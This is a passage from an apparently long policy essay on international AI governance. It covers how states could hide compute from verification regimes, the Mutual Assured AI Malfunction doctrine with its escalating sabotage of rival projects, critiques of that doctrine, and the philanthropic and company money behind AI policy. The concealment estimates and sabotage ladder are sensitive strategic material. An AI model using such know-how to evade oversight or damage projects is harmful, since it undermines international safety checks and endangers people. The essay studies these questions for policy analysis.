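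Teague and colleagues consider whether a cheater could hide 100,000 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would not. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians often have to clean or reconnect parts by hand. Satellites and ship-tracking systems could also spot the construction work. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would be more likely to use an underground site or a disguised building on land.

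### Why checks become harder over time

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. The table assumes that this amount falls by two-thirds each year and that the chips stay the same.

| Years from now | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Chips for a one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 24,700 | 25–37 MW |
| 1 | 33,300 | 33–50 MW | 8,200 | 8–12 MW |
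| 2 | 11,100 | 11–17 MW | 2,700 | 3–4 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4–6 MW | 900 | 0.9–1.4 MW |

On this assumption, the patient cheater's site shrinks within a year to about 10 MW, a size that satellites can't reliably detect. Newer chips would make it even smaller. Developers might also learn to train across consumer graphics cards, which most proposals would leave untracked. AI could also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers by doing work that now takes hundreds of engineers.

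If governments succeeded in tracking new chips, a cheater could not replace its hidden chips as they failed, but this would help only a little. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, 73 per cent would still work after three years. By then, on the table's assumption, better algorithms would let each chip do as much as 27 could at the start.

These figures are for matching today's frontier, so they matter most under a moratorium, when declared models would stand still.

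Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is too low to enforce by satellite. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. A hundred of them in a 12-metre container, using roughly 0.1 MW, would pass the ceiling in about ten months. Sixteen would take about five years. This helps explain why their draft agreement would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 chips and restrict research on better algorithms.

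Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. They can't rule out that, even today, a government trying to conceal chips could have hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 each. Verification is therefore strongest for agreements that limit the largest training runs and begin soon.

### What would happen to a cheater

Evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other side first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand stricter checks, require a temporary shutdown and impose partial penalties. Refusing an inspection could itself be a violation. For a serious breach, the options include sanctions, cutting off chips, leaving the agreement and attacking the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who support an agreement, admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough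 to deter a great power. Baruch's problem also remains, since no international body could force the United States or China to accept a punishment, so each government would have to rely largely on its own power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain the race even without a treaty. In their view, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate the world with AI or lose control of it, and knowing this would deter both states from attempting dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the leading powers' position.

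The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to disrupt a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons they could use to answer an attack.

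The threatened measures become steadily more severe:

1. Spies watch the rival's project.
2. Agents or hackers secretly degrade its training runs.
3. The state openly launches cyberattacks on its data centres.
4. As a last resort, the state physically attacks the data centres or, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds, their energy supply.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if each state can detect a dangerous project and damage it in time, and its rival believes that it would. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation steps in advance, open data centres to some inspection and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against protecting a project so heavily that rivals take it for a bid for dominance.

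### Objections to MAIM

Researchers disagree about where to draw the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at recursive self-improvement without human help. The researcher David Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely what would provoke retaliation. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI's share of the research inside a company grows gradually and out of sight. METR's finding that AI already nearly doubles the pace of research at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to tell when AI no longer needed human help.

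AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals include more transparency. That is true, but a state that has promised to strike early has more reason to act on bad intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there.

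Critics also doubt that frontier projects will remain easy to sabotage. AI could help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and states could guard their sites more closely. If cyberattacks stopped working, states would have only missiles left to use. Better algorithms and dispersed training would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so MAIM could delay progress but not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's projects are too big and produce too much heat to bury easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that protecting them would take time and slow their research. They want states to rely on MAIM only for some years, until they can move to something easier to verify. Even in that time, MAIM conflicts with other safety measures, because defences against model theft also keep saboteurs out.

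A team led by RAND's Iskander Rehman questions whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it might as well continue. On this reasoning, the threat works only if sabotage would do more harm than the loss of the project itself, and much of that extra harm comes from the most violent measures, which carry the greatest risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These effects would probably slow the race, but they would offer little protection if the state retaliated after the first attack.

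Rehman's team also calls the threat coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage would be self-defence. Washington and Beijing could each make that claim about the other. Many Americans see their country's lead as protection against China, and would probably regard a Chinese attack on their data centres as an act of war.

Others at RAND propose making states less afraid of losing the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make American AI more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it open to sabotage. Their strategy is inspired by Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear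 rivalry.

Plan A tries to get the benefit of MAIM through consent. Each country would agree to build its new data centres within the other's reach. If the deal collapsed, a government that had accepted the loss of those chips in advance would have less reason to treat it as the start of a war.

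## Think tanks, philanthropic funders and company money

Foundations, technology billionaires and AI companies pay for much of the work behind the rival strategies. Their money goes to think tanks that write reports and train advisers, and to lobbying, advertising and election campaigns. Grant pages and election filings show many of the amounts, but it is much harder to show that a payment changed a policy.

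### Who pays whom

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Since 2014 it has directed more than $4 billion in grants to causes ranging from global health to AI, according to a copy of its website kept by Longterm Wiki.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it thought national-security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It hoped better advice would make officials more careful, but it also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and so encourage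 harmful regulation.

Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to $101.9 million. CSET's other funders give much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists $3 million in 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation added $275,000 in 2024.

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, now runs RAND. Open Philanthropy lists gifts to RAND of $2.5 million and $5 million in 2024, and it later gave another $6 million. Matheny could spend all three gifts as he saw fit. A fourth gift, of $10 million, followed in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

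The table's election figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The figures for the Horizon Institute, which places technology specialists in government, come from Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The figure for the smallest grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — AI Governance Research (2023)* (2026).

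| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Year | What the recipient argues or does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $101.9 million in three grants | 2019 and 2021 | Its researchers have argued that democracies should shape AI together |
| Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $3.3 million in two grants | 2022 and 2024 | The same |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $23.5 million in four gifts | Since 2024 | Its researchers have argued both for a democratic lead and for mutual restraint |
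| Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures | Horizon Institute | $2.9 million to start, then $11.8 million | Second amount in 2023 | Places specialists in government and think tanks |
| Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities | $154,801 | 2023 | Research on security features in AI hardware |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and others | Leading the Future | $125 million | 2025–2026 | Light regulation under one national rulebook |
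| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | 2026 | Stronger government oversight of AI |

Eric Schmidt has argued for American leadership through several organisations. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, and later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continues the commission's work. According to Responsible Statecraft, he started a company called White Stork in 2023 to develop attack drones for Ukraine. This gives him a business interest in military AI, although he had been warning about China for years before he founded the company.

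People who fear losing control of AI can disagree completely about whether to race. Amodei proposed the entente, while the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### How ideas reach officials

A think tank can influence government by training people who later work there. Horizon's head wants to create a pipeline of public servants who understand technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice offers placements of 6 to 12 months in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Horizon has placed more than 150 people, over 90 per cent of whom moved on to full-time policy jobs. It pays each fellow $113,000, so the $11.8 million grant would pay about 100 fellows, before other costs.

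Open Philanthropy has also funded smaller programmes. It gave Georgetown about $486,000 for policy fellowships in 2021 and 2022, and recommended $400,000 for AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. According to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, the foundation thought the seminars could "identify and empower influential experts", which it called a key part of its strategy. Grants of this size can matter because few people specialise in AI policy. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described the debate on AI export policy as the work of a "small group of actors".

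Companies more often address officials directly. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a five-point plan. Companies also send policy proposals to the White House and help write bills, such as the industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October 2026.

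Unofficial dialogues, often called track-two diplomacy, let researchers and former officials from rival countries discuss subjects that their governments avoid. Private organisations also give officials a place to explain their policies, as the nonprofit National Committee on U.S.-China Relations did for Bessent in November. In July, the committee (2026) had held a public discussion of the export controls on Anthropic's models. The effect of private talks is hard to trace because participants usually promise not to quote one another.

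### Chip controls from think tank to White House

The chip controls are the clearest case of a policy that people from this network helped make. In *Agile Alliances*, a report from its first two years, CSET urged the United States to work with allies against authoritarian uses of AI. Tarun Chhabra was one of the report's five co-authors. Ben Buchanan, another member of CSET's founding team, studied cybersecurity and statecraft.

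In 2021 Schmidt's commission, on which Matheny served, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan all went to work in the Biden White House. Transformer cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work on the October 2022 controls to several people, including these three, who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts how the administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024.

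This is good evidence that people Open Philanthropy had supported helped make the policy, but not that the foundation asked for it. In its published reasons for the 2019 grant, the foundation didn't mention export controls, and it warned against the pursuit of superiority that the controls later served. Washington had also begun to restrict Chinese access to chip technology, including ASML's best machines, before CSET could have had much influence. Biden's officials might have adopted broad controls without any of these three advisers, though perhaps later or in a cruder form.

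The network's power proved limited after 2024, when the think tanks kept their grants and experts but lost their allies in the White House. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Within months the administration allowed sales to resume. National-security experts objected, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports, but in December the administration also approved the stronger H200. By then Chhabra was working for Anthropic and asking the Senate for stricter controls.

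### The study of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim examined how the technology industry used the story of a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites their paper as "When the chips are down". One of the four made the argument in Transformer before the paper appeared.

They trace the history of the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers, essays and congressional hearings, and compare it with what the people making it wanted from government. They date American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 development plan. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying in the Senate about Facebook's misuse of personal data, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

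Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for military spending. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

The paper concludes that the story has served policies as different as Biden's chip controls and Trump's deregulation, and has made international cooperation harder. It accepts that some people who tell the story sincerely believe it. In earlier work, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

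A history of this kind can show who made an argument and what they stood to gain. It is weaker evidence that the argument persuaded anyone, because officials may already have agreed with it. A second study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), comes closer to showing persuasion. It analyses the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses linked free development with American values before several senators took up the idea. By May 2025 the language had spread across party lines. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell on beating China.

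Yujia He and Richard Heeks give more weight to government. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", they find that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the story, because they see AI as vital to national security. The two accounts are compatible, since officials could have raised the fear while companies used it to support their own requests.

The authors have ties to the network they describe. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author was a resident journalist. The article discloses both facts and names Open Philanthropy among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, so the money did not stop them from criticising their funder. But the paper supports a view that many people in AI safety already held, that a race is dangerous.

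### Company lobbying and the 2026 elections

In March 2025, OpenAI made one of the plainest requests to be justified by the AI race. It sent the Trump administration 15 pages of proposals, which asked for protection from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI asks US for relief from AI rules*, the company also argued that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American ones did not. It made this argument because it wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted works without permission.

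In *OpenAI #11*, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's position on copyright was defensible, but not the language it used. The Internet Governance Project (2025) found it ironic that OpenAI used the Chinese threat to argue against more than 780 state measures. It warned that the same reasoning could justify restrictions on any Chinese-made digital product, even home routers.

In May 2026 the leading laboratories still wanted a single federal standard, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), but they had begun to accept what OpenAI's Chris Lehane called "reverse federalism", in which states take the lead by passing similar laws.

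Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, then campaigned in the congressional elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a huge fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. Its spokesman said it wanted a national framework that would help to win the race against China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its advertisements avoided AI and covered subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, so the election results are weak evidence of what voters think of an AI race.

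Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic told the group's nonprofit arm not to spend the company's gifts on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. But if Anthropic pays for the group's other work, the group can still spend more of its unrestricted money on campaigns.

Both sides also keep some of their donors secret. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Public First has received millions from undisclosed donors. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run political issue ads without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The group also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's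 *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent in primaries.

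Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed one opponent without electing someone who clearly shared its views. Its effect is just as hard to judge in Montana, where a Republican backed by $877,000 of advertising from a super PAC linked to Brockman won a primary by 30 points, a margin wide enough that he might have won without the advertising.

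Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, so its victories there prove little. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans either network backed in close races also lost. In October even Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

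Election results may still understate what the money achieves. A legislator who saw more than $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write a similar bill, and nobody would record that decision. But Bores told The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, which is the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted.

### Did money capture the policy?

Critics of safety philanthropy say that a single foundation made one set of ideas look like a broad consensus. It funded CSET, RAND, fellows in Congress and some of the journalists who report on them. A White House adviser, a think-tank expert and a congressional fellow might all support chip controls and all owe part of their careers to the same donor. The foundation also had ties to the companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Leading the Future's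 spokesman appeals to this suspicion when he speaks of "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

In Open Philanthropy's defence, it publishes its grants and often its reasons for them, unlike the donors behind Delaware corporations. Its funding has also not bound recipients or their staff to its views. CSET's former staff helped to build a policy of technological superiority, which the foundation had feared in 2019. At RAND, Matheny has called for democratic advantage, while Mazarr proposes mutual restraint. The grants are also modest compared with company money. Leading the Future raised more for one election than CSET received from Open Philanthropy in three grants.

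A subtler version of the charge, and one that is harder to answer, is that a funder doesn't need to buy anyone's opinion if it can choose people who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. His views were his own, but the grant gave him a staff and an audience that others did not have.

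Critics of industry make the opposite charge, that companies used China to win subsidies and escape regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, identified the industry and the American defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the race. It later argued that the industry, which had been resisting rules, was now also seeking government support, a phase it calls "AI Arms Race 2.0". Conservatives make a similar complaint. In *Big AI subsidizes the Left*, Grogan wants the United States to outcompete China but warns Republicans not to let OpenAI and Anthropic "turn patriotic language into a protection racket".

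NonZero Newsletter's *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* suggests that hawkish talk is a lobbying tactic, but only as a hypothesis. The usual reply is that Washington had its own reasons to compete with China. A guest in the discussion led by Hass said that some people on both sides do see a race, but that the race doesn't motivate most American policy. The companies also disagree with one another. Nvidia wants to sell China chips that Anthropic wants to withhold, so Washington can't satisfy both.

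Critics have funders too. Humanity AI, a group of foundations, gave AI Now $500,000, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Neither this grant nor Coefficient's funding of RAND discredits the recipient's argument. Better evidence of a bought opinion would be a think tank that reversed its position soon after a grant, or a funder that withdrew its support after an unwelcome report.

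On the evidence so far, philanthropic and company money both bought access. Philanthropy's success is better documented, because its former grantees held the jobs responsible for writing the 2022 controls. After 2025, companies got much of the deregulation they wanted, but from a president who already favoured it.

### What funders could support next

According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient's open call for AI governance work lists human extinction and permanent loss of power to misaligned AI among the dangers the funder wants to reduce. A funder with that aim could support any of four kinds of work, which fit different strategies.

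Verification research is the strongest candidate for philanthropic money because no company earns much from it. Harack and colleagues thought five years of serious effort could make it possible to check compliance with rules on data-centre computing, and governments would need the results before they could sign an agreement. The Rethink Priorities grant for hardware security was an early example, but Leading the Future spent about 52 times as much opposing Bores alone. Even without an agreement, some of this research could help the US government find smuggled chips.

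Unofficial diplomacy is cheap as well. The Wilson Center seminars cost $200,000 a year, and a series of meetings between American and Chinese specialists might cost a few times that because of travel and translation. The participants could suggest which accidents the two governments should report through their new incident channel, which Trump and Xi left undefined. But they could not commit anyone, and Chinese participants might not be able to speak freely.

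Philanthropic support for middle powers makes sense mainly when it pays for evaluators, inspectors and policy staff. No foundation could afford to fund a joint frontier model. Leicht estimates that one would cost $125 billion a year, and all the grants that Coefficient has directed since 2014 would cover about 12 days of that.

Funders who favour a democratic lead have the least reason to pay for computing, since the large American companies already spend far more on it than any foundation could. They could do more by funding research on how to enforce export controls, prevent model theft, and let allies hold the US government to the coalition's rules. AI companies are unlikely to fund research on holding the US government to those rules, because it is their own government and may be their best customer.
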